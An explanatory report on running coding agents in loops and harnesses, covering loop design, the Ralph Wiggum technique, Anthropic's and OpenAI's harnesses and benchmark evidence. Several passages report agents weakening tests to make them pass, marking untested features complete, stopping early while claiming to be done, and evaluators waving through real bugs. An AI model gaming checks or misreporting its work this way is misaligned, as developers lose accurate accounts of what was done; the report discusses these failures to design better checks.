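# Delegating Software Work to Autonomous Coding Agents: Design Principles, Common Failures and the Evidence

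## What delegating work to a coding agent involves

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. At first, developers typed one request at a time and read each response before typing the next. Some now hand over a whole task. They describe the result they want and how to recognise it, and the agent writes code, runs it, checks the outcome and tries again without anyone watching the individual steps. Developers who delegate this way have to decide beforehand what counts as finished, when to give up and how much to spend, which they could otherwise judge as the work progressed.

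### What people mean by a loop

Developers usually call such an arrangement a loop, which can be confusing because the word already had two other meanings in this field. In ordinary programming, a loop is an instruction to repeat a step, such as counting the lines in each file in a folder, without involving a language model.

Every coding agent also has a loop inside it. A harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions, limits and memory, sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, such as to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) uses this cycle to define an agent as a model that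 "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In a worked example from Anthropic's documentation, the model reads a faulty login module and its tests, edits the module, re-runs the tests and, once all three pass, writes a closing message.

Delegation adds a layer outside that cycle, which Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, calls a loop specification. This is a reusable description of delegated work that a person writes and gives to the harness. It consists of a trigger, a goal, a check, a stopping rule and a memory. The inner cycle ends when the model produces a final message, which is in effect its own judgement that it has finished. A loop specification replaces that judgement with a condition someone chose in advance.

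Macedo's criterion is that a recurring job needs one only if the result of each attempt changes what the agent does next. A daily summary of the morning's messages doesn't meet this criterion because yesterday's summary has no bearing on today's, so a prompt on a timer is enough. Repairing broken software does, because the error that remains after one attempt is the best guide to the next.

### The five parts of a nightly repair job

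One small example of delegated work is a job that repairs failing tests overnight. A test is a short program that runs a piece of the software and checks the result against the expected one. Most teams have a suite of hundreds or thousands of tests, which they run through continuous integration, a service that builds the software and runs the suite whenever somebody changes the code. A developer who wants to change the shared code opens a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it. The nightly job looks for failing tests, starts an agent to fix them, and opens a pull request for the team to inspect in the morning.

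```
every night at 02:00                                # trigger
    read repair-notes.md                            # memory
    run the test suite
    if every test passes: stop as NOTHING TO DO

    repeat
        tell the agent: "Make the failing tests     # goal
            pass without editing any test.
            The notes list earlier attempts."
        restore the original test files             # check
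        run the test suite
        add the attempt and its result to the notes # memory


# stopping rule
        if every test passes:
            open a pull request; stop as SUCCESS
        if the agent needs a person's decision: stop as BLOCKED
        if two attempts in a row fixed nothing: stop as STALLED
        if attempts = 8 or spending > $20: stop as OUT OF BUDGET
```

The limits of eight attempts and twenty dollars are arbitrary, but the rest follows common practice fairly closely. *Loop Engineering*, by the software engineer Osmani (2026), describes a more elaborate version. Each morning, it reads the previous day's continuous-integration failures, has one agent draft a fix and another review it, and puts whatever it cannot handle in an inbox.

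**The trigger** here is a clock. It could also be a person typing a command, or an event such as a failed build. Claude Code's `/loop` command re-runs a prompt at an interval, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it works only within an open session, and each recurring task expires after seven days. A job that must run every night for months needs a scheduled task in the cloud or on a desktop machine, or GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service.

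**The goal** states the outcome and anything that must not change. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* contrasts "improve performance", which doesn't define when the work is finished, with a request to bring a named delay below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark while the correctness tests keep passing. In the repair job, the ban on editing tests matters most, because an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it. This is a case of reward hacking, which means meeting the measured criterion without doing the intended task.

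**The check** determines whether a result is acceptable. The script above restores the test files and runs the suite itself, so a mistaken report from the agent cannot end the job. Claude Code's built-in `/goal` command works differently. It keeps an agent working until a stated condition holds, and after each turn a second, smaller model classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. According to Anthropic, that model receives only the conversation and does not run commands or open files, so the user has to choose a condition that the agent's visible output can demonstrate, such as a test command finishing without errors.

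**The stopping rule** ends the job in one of five states: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or out of budget. Macedo insists that an error or an exhausted budget must never count as success, and OpenAI makes the same distinction for Codex. Only success leaves a pull request, so a developer who finds none needs the recorded state to know whether the tests were fine, the agent had stopped making progress or the budget ran out.

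**The memory** is a file of notes. The job needs one because a language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long sessions fill it. One remedy is a context reset, in which the harness starts a fresh session whose only record of earlier sessions is the files they wrote. The other is compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary so that the same session can continue. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that compaction preserves continuity but does not give the model a clean start. It reports that a reset does, but that a reset uses extra text and time and works only if the notes hold enough for the next session to pick up the work. In the repair job, every night begins with a reset, so the agent will repeat a failed idea from the night before unless the file mentions it. The file's location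 also matters because Anthropic's cloud tasks start from a fresh copy of the project, so notes that exist only on a developer's laptop never reach the agent.

Developers can hand over this work in stages. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) sorts loops by what the person hands over. In ordinary conversation, the agent can already take over some of the checking. In a goal-based loop, the developer also hands over the decision of when to stop, and in a time-based loop, the decision of when to start. In what Anthropic calls a proactive loop, the developer hands over even the prompt, because the agent finds its own work. The nightly repair job is a proactive loop, with no person involved until the pull request appears.

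### Five levels of check

Some checks are much more trustworthy than others. Macedo ranks them from most to least rigorous.

| Level | What decides | Example from the nightly repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deterministic test | A command that gives the same verdict on the same code | The test suite finishes and returns the code for "no failures" |
| 2. Rule | A fixed constraint on the text of the code | A linter, a program that scans code for forbidden patterns, finds none |
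| 3. Delayed field result | What happens in real use | The repaired version runs for a day without new errors |
| 4. Model judge | A language model's opinion | A second model grades the repair against written criteria |
| 5. Person | A human decision | A developer reads the pull request and approves it |

Deterministic tests and rules are objective, can run unattended and give immediate results. Field results are also objective, but slow. Model judges and people give opinions rather than measurements, and Macedo warns mainly against reporting a model's opinion as confidently as a test result. If a model judge is unavoidable, Macedo wants it to be a different model from the one that did the work.

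Macedo's ladder places exit codes (the numbers programs return to signal success or failure) at level 1 but lists "tests" among the delayed results at level 3, next to releasing the software to users. Most test suites return an exit code, so they could fit either level. A sensible reading is that a suite that finishes in minutes belongs at level 1 and one that takes until the next day belongs at level 3, but two people could easily sort the same loop differently.

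### From shell scripts to "loop engineering"

Developers ran agents in loops well before the practice had a name. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to March 2024, when the AI researcher Andrew Ng reported that GPT-3.5, run in an agent loop, solved up to 95.1% of a set of short programming problems, while the newer GPT-4 solved 67.0% without a loop. In July 2025, the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published a one-line shell script that runs outside a coding agent and restarts it indefinitely on the same instructions. The script spread slowly at first. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) dates its wide popularity to the last weeks of 2025 and an official Anthropic plugin to that December. Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, recalls that people mostly tried such scripts on personal projects, where a failure did little harm. Vendors then built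 looping into their products. Claude Code added `/loop` in March 2026, Codex added goals in April, and Claude Code added `/goal` in May.

The term "loop engineering" came into use within a week in June 2026. In an interview published on June 2, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said he no longer prompted the model himself and that his job was now to write loops. On June 7 Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, told developers to stop prompting their agents and design loops that prompt them instead. His post had more than eight million views by mid-July. Osmani's essay, published the same day as the post, called the practice "loop engineering", though Osmani described himself as sceptical and warned about cost. Not everyone agreed that the practice was new, and by July 17 Steinberger was asking whether people had already moved on to talking about "graphs", meaning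 several loops joined together.

### How developers build and use loops

Despite the publicity, there is little information on what people do in practice. Macedo read all fifty entries in the Loop Library, a public catalogue of loops for others to copy, and classified each by hand. Half rely mainly on a deterministic test and another fifth on a rule, so 70% have a check that can run unattended. Eleven of the fifty (22%) depend on a model judge, and one on a person. Most (74%) have a named end state. Fewer have the parts that would let a loop run without its owner. A person starts 78% of them, a schedule 12% and an event 10%, and only 32% have a developed form of lasting memory. Macedo concludes that practitioners have made much more progress on knowing when work is done than on getting it to run by itself.

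This description fits the catalogue but may not hold beyond it. One person did the coding, guessing where an entry was ambiguous, and the untidy rung could shift loops between the deterministic and delayed levels, though this would not change the 76% share with some objective check. The entries are also designs that somebody chose to publish. Careful authors probably write up their end states more often than careless ones, and a recipe for strangers may leave the trigger to whoever copies it, which would inflate the share that start by hand. Above all, a catalogue doesn't show how many projects run these loops or whether the loops work.

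Lulla and colleagues counted how many open-source projects run coding agents in loops. They began with 36,710 actively maintained repositories on GitHub (a repository holds a project's code and the history of its changes), removed duplicates and those no longer reachable, and searched the remaining 36,487 in August 2026. Their scripts looked for files that start any of eight coding tools on a schedule or after an event, and for change histories that suggested an agent at work, such as updates at regular intervals. Language models proposed a verdict on each of the 256 candidates found, and one of the researchers then checked it against archived run logs. They confirmed loops in 217 repositories, or 0.59% of those searched.

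Checking the logs was useful because GitHub marks some runs as successful when the agent has done nothing. One project had logged 6,290 runs of a workflow for sorting incoming issues, but the agent had not started in any of the runs the researchers examined.

The true share is probably higher than 0.59%, but it is hard to guess how much higher. Claude Code's `/loop` and timers on a developer's own machine leave no trace on GitHub, and the researchers did not check a sample of the repositories that their scripts passed over. The study also did not cover private company code, where the boldest claims come from. But the count includes more than delegated programming. In 180 of the 217 projects, the loop ran on events, mostly to review pull requests automatically, so the typical agent in this sample comments on code rather than writing it. Only 21 ran on a schedule, as the nightly repair job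 does, and another 15 ran on both. Developers had switched off 12 of the 217 by the time of the search.

The two sets of figures on triggers are compatible, because Lulla and colleagues left out workflows that a person has to start each time, which are the main kind in Macedo's catalogue. Practitioners recommend keeping a loop's notes in files alongside the code, but the search found no such files on the projects' main branches. Some loops do carry information between runs. The models that labelled the 256 candidates marked 35 as doing so, and one project kept its memory on a side branch that the search did not cover. Still, the recommended practice seems to be rare in public code.

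Neither study measured whether loops help. Lulla and colleagues also reviewed eleven practitioner sources, including blog posts, newsletters and an interview, and found broad agreement on what a good loop contains but no systematic evidence for the claimed benefits. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the sources build on Osmani's posts. The large figures, about 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week at the payments company Stripe and 423 security fixes in one month for the Firefox browser, are self-reported, and the researchers know of no published study or dataset behind either. They have designed an experiment to compare agents with and without an explicit goal on the same tasks, but have not yet run it. Macedo proposes measuring cost per accepted change, which is total spending divided by the number of changes that passed the check and were kept, and adds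 that practitioners almost never calculate it.

Advice on delegation rests mainly on experience, with some support from experiments on single techniques such as self-correction, and experienced people disagree. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, favours a simple loop that gives each fresh session one item, uses tests to reject bad work and retries. Engineers at Anthropic have built a more structured system, with separate agents to plan the work, write the code and test the result. Others want a person to read every change before accepting it. Osmani's view is close to this, as he expects the quality of his own product to suffer if he stops reviewing the code.

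## The case for a simple loop that keeps trying

Some developers think that a capable model that keeps working from a fixed prompt can do most of the work on a software project. Their usual example is the Ralph Wiggum technique, the method behind Huntley's one-line script. It is named after a dim but cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. "It's kind of dumb, it's kind of lovable and it never gives up," Huntley explained in the early 2026 podcast *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*.

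### How the technique works

This is the whole script.

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The first part means "repeat forever", and the rest passes the same file of instructions to a new session of the coding agent.

Huntley first discusses the requirements with the agent at length, then has it write specifications, one per file. Each pass of the loop then goes roughly as follows.

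1. The agent reads the specifications and a plan file, which lists the missing features in order of priority.
2. It chooses the item it considers most important and searches the code in case that item already exists.
3. It writes the code and runs the tests for that part.
4. If the tests pass, it updates the plan and commits the change, which saves it to the project's version history.
5. The session ends, and the next one starts with an empty context window.

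Huntley finds that results get worse as the context window fills, so the loop resets the context. Huntley also distrusts compaction, because a summary may drop the specifications, after which the model "starts making stuff up". Doing one item per pass keeps each session short enough to avoid both problems. Dex considers these small, separate sessions the whole point of the loop, and complains that Anthropic's official plugin reproduces only the endless looping.

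The loop also needs a check that rejects bad work, which Huntley calls back pressure. This can be a compiler, a test suite, a static analyser (a program that looks for errors without running the code) or a security scanner. The check's speed matters as well as its strictness. Huntley chose the language Rust for its strict compiler, but the compiler is slow and models rarely write correct Rust at the first attempt, so each item took more attempts and each attempt took longer.

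The original loop has no stopping rule, so a person has to interrupt it. cmdcolin (2026) describes a common variant that stops when the agent prints an agreed completion phrase or the loop reaches a maximum number of passes. The pass limit is a safeguard, but the completion phrase makes stopping depend once again on the agent's own judgement that it has finished.

### Learning from the failures

Huntley expects the loop to go wrong and uses each failure to decide what instruction to add. His post compares the agent to a child who keeps falling off a slide until somebody puts up a sign. When the agent's searches missed existing code and it wrote the same feature twice, Huntley added an instruction not to assume that anything was missing. When it wrote placeholders that compiled but did nothing, he added a ban on them in capital letters. The agent may also add some instructions itself, by recording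 the right build commands in a file that later sessions read.

This works only if somebody notices the failure. Huntley watched the agent's output for recurring mistakes, but still took a month to discover that one specification gave the same keyword two conflicting meanings. The prompt also grows as instructions accumulate, even though the script stays simple. Huntley's published prompt has about two dozen instructions, allows up to 500 subagents (helper sessions that the main agent starts) and asks for the ten most important items rather than one.

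### Why added machinery may not last

The best argument for keeping the design simple is that models improve faster than people can build around their weaknesses. Huntley says the prompts he wrote to control earlier models "no longer apply" and calls such knowledge "disposable", though he still thinks it worth acquiring. Max Kanat-Alexander, quoted by Lulla and colleagues, expects that anything developers must know about a tool "would eventually become baked into its default workflow". The vendors' `/loop` and `/goal` commands fit that prediction. Anthropic has also removed parts of its own harness as its models improved.

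Huntley's second argument is about reliability. He compares several agents working together to microservices, which are small programs that run separately and exchange messages. Microservices are hard to manage even when each one behaves predictably, and he expects unpredictable agents to be "a red hot mess".

Results from minimal harnesses gave this view some early support. In September 2025, a developer of mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness, reported that with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it solved 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests (klieret, 2025). But those tasks are short, and the same harness does much worse on long ones, as described below.

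The argument also applies to Huntley's own technique, since a file of warnings about one model's habits is a form of machinery. By the time of the podcast, he was building a far more elaborate system called Loom, with its own source control and file system. The basic pattern has lasted better than the warnings. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (November 2026) used the pattern as a research method, running Claude Opus 5 in fresh sessions with a fixed instruction file and keeping only what each session committed.

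### What people have built

Four projects are documented well enough to compare. The first is CURSED, a programming language with slang keywords, which Huntley describes in *i ran Claude in a loop for three months*. The second is a set of ports (rewrites of existing programs in another language or framework) that Dex and others made at a hackathon. *RepoMirror* (2026), a third party's notes on that project, gives the totals. The third is the programmer vjeux's port of the battle simulator Pokémon Showdown, and the fourth is Dex's clean-up of some messy web code. All the figures come from the builders themselves.

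| Project | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURSED | 3 months | Not published | A working compiler, with an incomplete standard library and half-finished editor extensions |
| Hackathon ports | 1 night | About $800 | Six ports, about 1,100 commits |
| Pokémon simulator | 4 weeks | Not published | About 100,000 lines of Rust, 5,000 commits |
| Web code clean-up | 6 hours | Not published | A pull request that the team liked but never merged |

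The hackathon is the only case with a total cost, but its cost per accepted change is unknown. The agents committed after every file they edited, so the total of 1,100 commits doesn't measure how much useful work they did.

The Pokémon port has the best measure of success. vjeux ran the same battles through the old and new versions, using the same random numbers, and found that 80 of the first 2.4 million came out differently. For three weeks the agent fixed about one mismatch every 20 minutes, and vjeux says he never had to step in during that work.

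Getting to that stage took a good deal of engineering. With a simple prompt, the agent produced thousands of lines that compiled, but it simplified anything difficult and defined the same concept differently in separate files. vjeux then had a script copy each original function into the new code as a comment, put every function in its own file, and spent time between runs correcting the agent's direction. In the conclusion, vjeux credits the agent but also mentions "constant babysitting". vjeux could not get Huntley's Ralph loop to work and instead used a script that kept pasting the prompt into a running session. The project is therefore good evidence for persistence with an exact check, but its only evidence about context resets is that vjeux found the agent "dumb" again after each compaction.

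### How it compares with other loops

Builders rarely publish their failures, so controlled comparisons are more informative. *EdgeBench* (2026) includes a small one. Two models worked on 14 long tasks for up to 12 hours each under three conditions. In the first, the base condition, the harness kept one session going and restarted it if it crashed. In the second, the agent also kept an explicit goal. In the third, a Ralph loop started fresh sessions that read a progress file, and the harness added the evaluator's feedback to that file.

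| Model | Base | With goal | Ralph loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.6 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1 | 31.8 | 27.6 |

On average, the Ralph loop made little difference. But all three conditions were persistent, so the test mostly shows that context resets added little benefit beyond persistence. Results also varied widely by task. With GPT-5.5, the Ralph loop beat the base condition on nine tasks and lost on five, scoring 24 points higher on one and 21 lower on another. Each score averages at most three runs, so some of this variation is probably chance.

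Agents complete more work when they are made to keep trying. In *LoopsBench*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 112 long programming projects, with and without an outer loop that sent them back to unfinished work. The loop raised the share of projects that Claude Opus 4.7 completed from 17% to 25%. It also raised completion for every other model except the old Qwen2.5-72B, which completed no projects with or without it. The best combination still failed on three projects out of four.

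Simpler designs did worse in other comparisons from the same study. With GPT-5.4 as the model throughout, OpenAI's Codex completed 13% of the projects without the outer loop, while mini-SWE-agent completed only 7% with it. At least on this benchmark, the loop did not make up for a weaker harness. In a separate comparison, a Ralph loop completed 8% of projects, compared with 18% for Claude Code's goal mode, 21% for Codex's goal mode and 24% for Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which divide the work among several agents. This is the worst published result for Huntley's technique, but it is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues present the figures as descriptions of particular configurations. Three of the four percentages are also impossible with 112 projects, so the runs probably did not all cover the same ones.

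### Objections and replies

Critics' first complaint is that results vary too much. Huntley agrees that "you will wake up to a broken code base" from time to time, and Dex reports that loops left running too long add features nobody wanted, such as post-quantum cryptography. They reply that code is now so easy to produce that it can be thrown away. Huntley either returns to an earlier version and restarts, or writes new prompts to rescue the work. When other people's edits conflicted with the web clean-up, Dex concluded that the easiest remedy was to run the loop again on the latest code. This answer is reasonable for a developer who can quickly recognise a bad night's work, but much weaker if the damage takes weeks to show.

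The technique also wastes tokens, the units of text by which vendors charge, because every session rereads the specifications. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Ralph loop* (2026), praises the simplicity but warns of "significant token cost" and rates the technique only as worth assessing. Huntley concedes that it is "incredibly inefficient" but says that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way costs $10.42 an hour, less than many people's wages, and that any gain in efficiency will lower the price further. However, we can't conclude much from an hourly rate unless we know how much of the hour's output is worth keeping.

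A more serious objection is that the loop adds one item at a time without architectural judgement, and tests rarely detect a poor overall design. The Pokémon port began with this problem. Singh, in *Ralph Loops Explained*, calls the technique "a volume play" whose output need not be coherent or correct. A commenter on the hackathon project in *We put a coding agent in a while loop* (2025) predicts a new kind of engineering job resembling "toxic site cleanup". Huntley answers that future agents will maintain the code, so human standards of tidiness matter less. But he largely concedes the objection by insisting that the technique needs senior engineers to guide it.

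Finally, the loop depends on existing checks. The training company Codely lists fast tests, a good architecture and a fast linter or compiler as preconditions. Huntley replies that the agent can write tests as it goes and note for later sessions why each one matters. Those tests help preserve behaviour that is already right, but they don't establish what the right behaviour is, which vjeux could take from the original simulator.

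### Which tasks suit it

Ports and migrations suit the method best, because the old program supplies both the design and the right answers. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark tests this kind of work by having a model rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, then comparing its outputs exactly with the original's, partly on held-out tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Another run lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. Epoch AI was testing models rather than loop designs, and the models may have seen some of the original programs in training.

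A simple loop also suits repetitive repairs that can be strictly checked. *BenchmarkAnything* (2026) uses a Ralph loop to get unfamiliar projects to build for a hardware simulator, and accepts a result only if the program builds in the required form, runs without crashing and completes the section to be measured. Each project fails in its own way, so a single attempt would often be useless, but the agent can use the error messages to decide what to try next.

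Even a port may need to be split into smaller tasks first. In its own migration work, the Eclipse Foundation (2026) found that a request to port a whole framework failed, while small tasks with explicit exit criteria succeeded. Huntley would let the agent split up the work, which is easier to justify when detailed specifications already exist.

The method is a poor choice when the developer doesn't yet know what they want. Dex had one loop write specifications for a personal productivity tool from a half-page description, and another loop build it. Dex didn't read the specifications or the code. The result was bad, and the specifications were "way off base". The method also adds little on short jobs, and Macedo recommends a `/goal` command for work that fits in one context window.

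Supporters of the technique disagree about using it on existing codebases. Huntley would not do so, and recommends it for new projects, where he expects it to get about 90% of the way. Dex uses it on existing code, but now runs a single pass each night so that the team has one small change to merge in the morning instead of fifty.

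## The case for building structure around the agent

Other developers put most of their effort into the agent's surroundings. They believe a coding agent does reliable work when people have written down what "finished" means, given the agent tools to try out the software, and set up checks that don't depend on its own judgment. Huntley's simple loop also uses specifications, tests and a plan file, so the approaches differ most clearly in how people respond to a failure. A simple loop makes another attempt, perhaps with one more instruction in the prompt. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a product that a team at OpenAI built entirely with Codex, and reports that the fix for a failure was almost never to "try harder". The engineers asked what tool, document or rule the agent lacked, and had Codex add it to the project.

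### A list of features that do not work yet

An early example is the harness in Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025). Anthropic's engineers had found that Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, could not produce a production-quality web application from a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat website. Three failures recurred.

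The agent tried to build the whole application at once. It often ran out of context halfway through a feature, and the next session had to guess what the unfinished code was for before it could get the basic application working again. Later in a project, a new session would find features already built and report that the job was done. The agent also marked features as complete without trying them as a user would. It ran unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, or sent single requests to the server, so it missed features that didn't work in the browser.

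To stop the agent from overreaching or finishing early, the engineers used the first session for setup. This initializing agent writes a script that starts the application, creates a progress file, makes the first commit and expands the user's request into a feature list. For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 entries, each with a description, test steps and a field that marked it as failing. The agent in a later session can see from the list how much is missing, even if the application looks complete.

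Every later session then follows roughly the same routine.

1. The agent reads the commit history, the progress file and the feature list.
2. It starts the application and tries something basic. In the clone, it opened a chat, sent a message and waited for the reply.
3. It chooses one failing feature, the most important, and builds only that.
4. It tests the feature in a real browser, which it operates through an automation tool.
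5. It marks the feature as passing, commits the code and adds a summary to the progress file.

The basic test in step 2 keeps the agent from adding features to an application that an earlier session broke. The prompt forbids the agent to change anything in the list except the pass field, and describes removing or editing tests as unacceptable. The engineers stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text. The limits on editing the list are still only instructions, and nothing in the design prevents the agent from ignoring them.

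Much of this resembles Huntley's technique. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the two "agents" are the same model with the same tools and differ only in their opening prompt. The main addition is a detailed description of the finished product, written before the work starts. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (2026) considers this the most valuable single step in a long run because it prevents the agent from redefining "done" partway through. But two Anthropic employees, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), recalled in their conference talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* that a list of hundreds of features could force later sessions to carry out the initializing agent's design mistakes.

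It is hard to judge how well the harness worked. Anthropic reports that browser testing improved results dramatically, but ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a review of the project, points out that Anthropic gave no completion rates, costs or baseline. The agent also couldn't see the browser's built-in pop-up alerts during testing, and features that used them had more bugs. Most importantly, the agent that built a feature still decided whether the feature passed.

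People outside Anthropic have seen the same failures. In *Babysitting the Agent*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes two weeks of opening supposedly finished work, finding the part that didn't function, and watching the agent fix only that part. Newer models have not ended the problem, and in mid-2026 Anthropic was still warning about "agentic laziness". The developer nibzard, who builds browser agents, illustrates it with an agent that handles twenty of fifty review items and then reports that it has finished.

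### A separate agent to test the work

Anthropic's second harness, published in March 2026, used a separate agent for testing. Its designer, Rajasekaran, had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre (*Harness design for long-running application development*, 2026). A separate evaluator tends to be generous too, because it is also a language model, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make an evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

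The first trials were in web-page design, where no test can show whether a result is good. One agent, the generator, built a page, and another, the evaluator, opened it in a browser, scored its design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique for the next version. A run took 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours. In the tenth round of a website for a Dutch art museum, the generator threw away a polished but predictable page and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, though Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a middle version to the last. Even the first drafts, made before any critique, were better than pages made without the criteria, so some of the improvement must have come from the criteria themselves, which the generator also received.

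For complete applications, Anthropic's harness had three agents, which communicated through files.

- The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It left out technical details, because an early mistake would have spread through everything built on it.
- The generator built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.
- The evaluator clicked through the running application and checked the server and database. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and a sprint failed if any grade fell below a fixed minimum.

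Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator had to agree on what "done" would mean. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, the evaluator pointed out weak tests or missing cases, and they revised the proposal until both accepted it. The planner could stay vague because this agreement gave the evaluator precise criteria to test. The agreement for one sprint, which covered a game's level editor, had 27 criteria.

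Rajasekaran gave this harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program in which users could design and play retro video games. Both used Opus 4.5. The time and cost figures come from Anthropic.

| | Single agent | Three-agent harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Scope | The request as given | 16 features in ten sprints |
| Playing a game | Characters appeared but did not respond to the controls | Playable, with rough physics |

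The single agent's program looked plausible until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The code connecting the characters to the game engine was broken, and nothing on the screen showed it. The harness avoided this problem because its evaluator played the games. The evaluator also found a fault in how the server ordered its web addresses, which Prabaker and Wilson say had passed the unit tests. The harness's version still had a level with a wall too high to jump, and new users had no way to know they should create characters before building a level.

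The harness clearly produced the better program, but it cost over 20 times as much. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent about 22 times and kept the best result, or had it test and repair its own program for six hours. Supporters of a simple loop recommend essentially the second option, but Anthropic doesn't report trying it. The comparison also used only one run of each design, and the person who judged the results had built the harness.

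The evaluator needed considerable tuning before it was useful. In early runs it found real bugs, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler faults. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements that a person would have made differently, and rewrote its prompt to correct them. After several rounds the grading seemed reasonable, although the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. Anyone who copies the three-agent design without this tuning may pay for an evaluator that approves nearly everything.

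### Retesting the harness when the model changes

The earlier harness depended on context resets, partly because of what Anthropic's engineers call context anxiety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would start wrapping up its work too early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Compaction did not cure this, so the harness had to start fresh sessions. When the engineers ran the same harness with Opus 4.5, the behaviour had gone, and the resets had become "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. Rajasekaran dropped them and let one session run throughout, with compaction. (Prabaker and Wilson date the change one model later, to Opus 4.6.)

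Rajasekaran concludes from this that each part of a harness is there because of an assumption that the model can't do something alone, which may be wrong or may become wrong when a better model arrives. Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the harness by removing many parts at once, but the results got worse and it was impossible to tell which part had mattered. Rajasekaran then tested the parts by removing them one at a time.

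Opus 4.6 came out during this work. With the new model, the generator no longer needed sprints and could build coherently for over two hours, so the evaluator tested the application after the whole build instead of after each feature. Anthropic kept the planner because without it the generator started coding immediately and built a less ambitious product. Anthropic tried the smaller harness by asking for a browser-based music production program. The job took about four hours and $124. The evaluator still found important gaps, such as a record button that recorded nothing and audio clips that users couldn't move. But the evaluator could not hear the program's music, which listeners thought was poor, according to Prabaker and Wilson.

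Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is just beyond what the model can do reliably alone, and unnecessary on easier tasks. This seems plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and switched to Opus 4.6 at the same time, and Anthropic does not report how Opus 4.6 performed with sprints. The music program was also a different task from the game maker, so its lower cost doesn't show that the smaller harness was cheaper.

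*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) provides better evidence. It varied planning, context management and tools across four models and two benchmarks of long coding tasks. Planning raised the weaker models' success rates but cost more. With the stronger models, it mainly saved money, and success rates fell slightly. Ready-made tools helped models that were poor at using the command line, while models that were good at it performed better and cost less with the command line alone. Context management mattered most when the context window was small.

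A team that upgrades from a weak model to a strong one should therefore expect some parts of its harness to stop helping, and a few to do harm. Whenever the model changes, the team should retest each part by removing it and running the same tasks again. Otherwise, it will keep parts built for weaknesses the new model doesn't have. The result of a removal test may also not hold after other parts change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the parts interact, so the effect of removing one depends on which others are present.

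This supports a good deal of Huntley's argument that knowledge of a model's quirks is disposable. Rajasekaran agrees that better models make some machinery unnecessary, but expects them also to make more ambitious harnesses worthwhile. On that view, developers will always have useful structure to build, but which structure is useful will change as models improve.

### A product with no hand-written code

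OpenAI applied the same thinking to a whole codebase. Lopopolo's team began with an empty repository in late August 2025 and banned hand-written code. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, including the tests, documentation and release tools, all written by Codex. The team of three engineers, which later grew to seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI were using the product, and Lopopolo estimates that it took about a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand.

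Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on an environment that gave Codex too little to work with. The engineers then let Codex start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it in a browser and search its logs and performance data. After that, they could ask for a startup time below 800 milliseconds, for example, and expect Codex to measure its own progress. Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often overnight.

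The team first put its instructions in one very long file, which failed. The file took up context that the agent needed for the task, it made every rule seem equally important, and parts of it went out of date without anyone noticing. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that directs Codex to a folder of design documents, plans and quality records. Linters check that these documents are current and correctly linked, and another agent regularly looks for pages that no longer match the code. The team also moves decisions from chat threads into the repository, since Codex has no other way to learn about them.

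Written advice was not enough to keep the code coherent, so the team enforced its architecture mechanically. Each business area has the same fixed layers, and code may depend on other layers in one direction only. Custom linters reject code that breaks this rule, and Codex reads the repair instructions in their error messages. Within these limits, Codex has considerable freedom. For example, it must validate incoming data but may choose how. Lopopolo says companies usually postpone strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but a team using coding agents needs it early.

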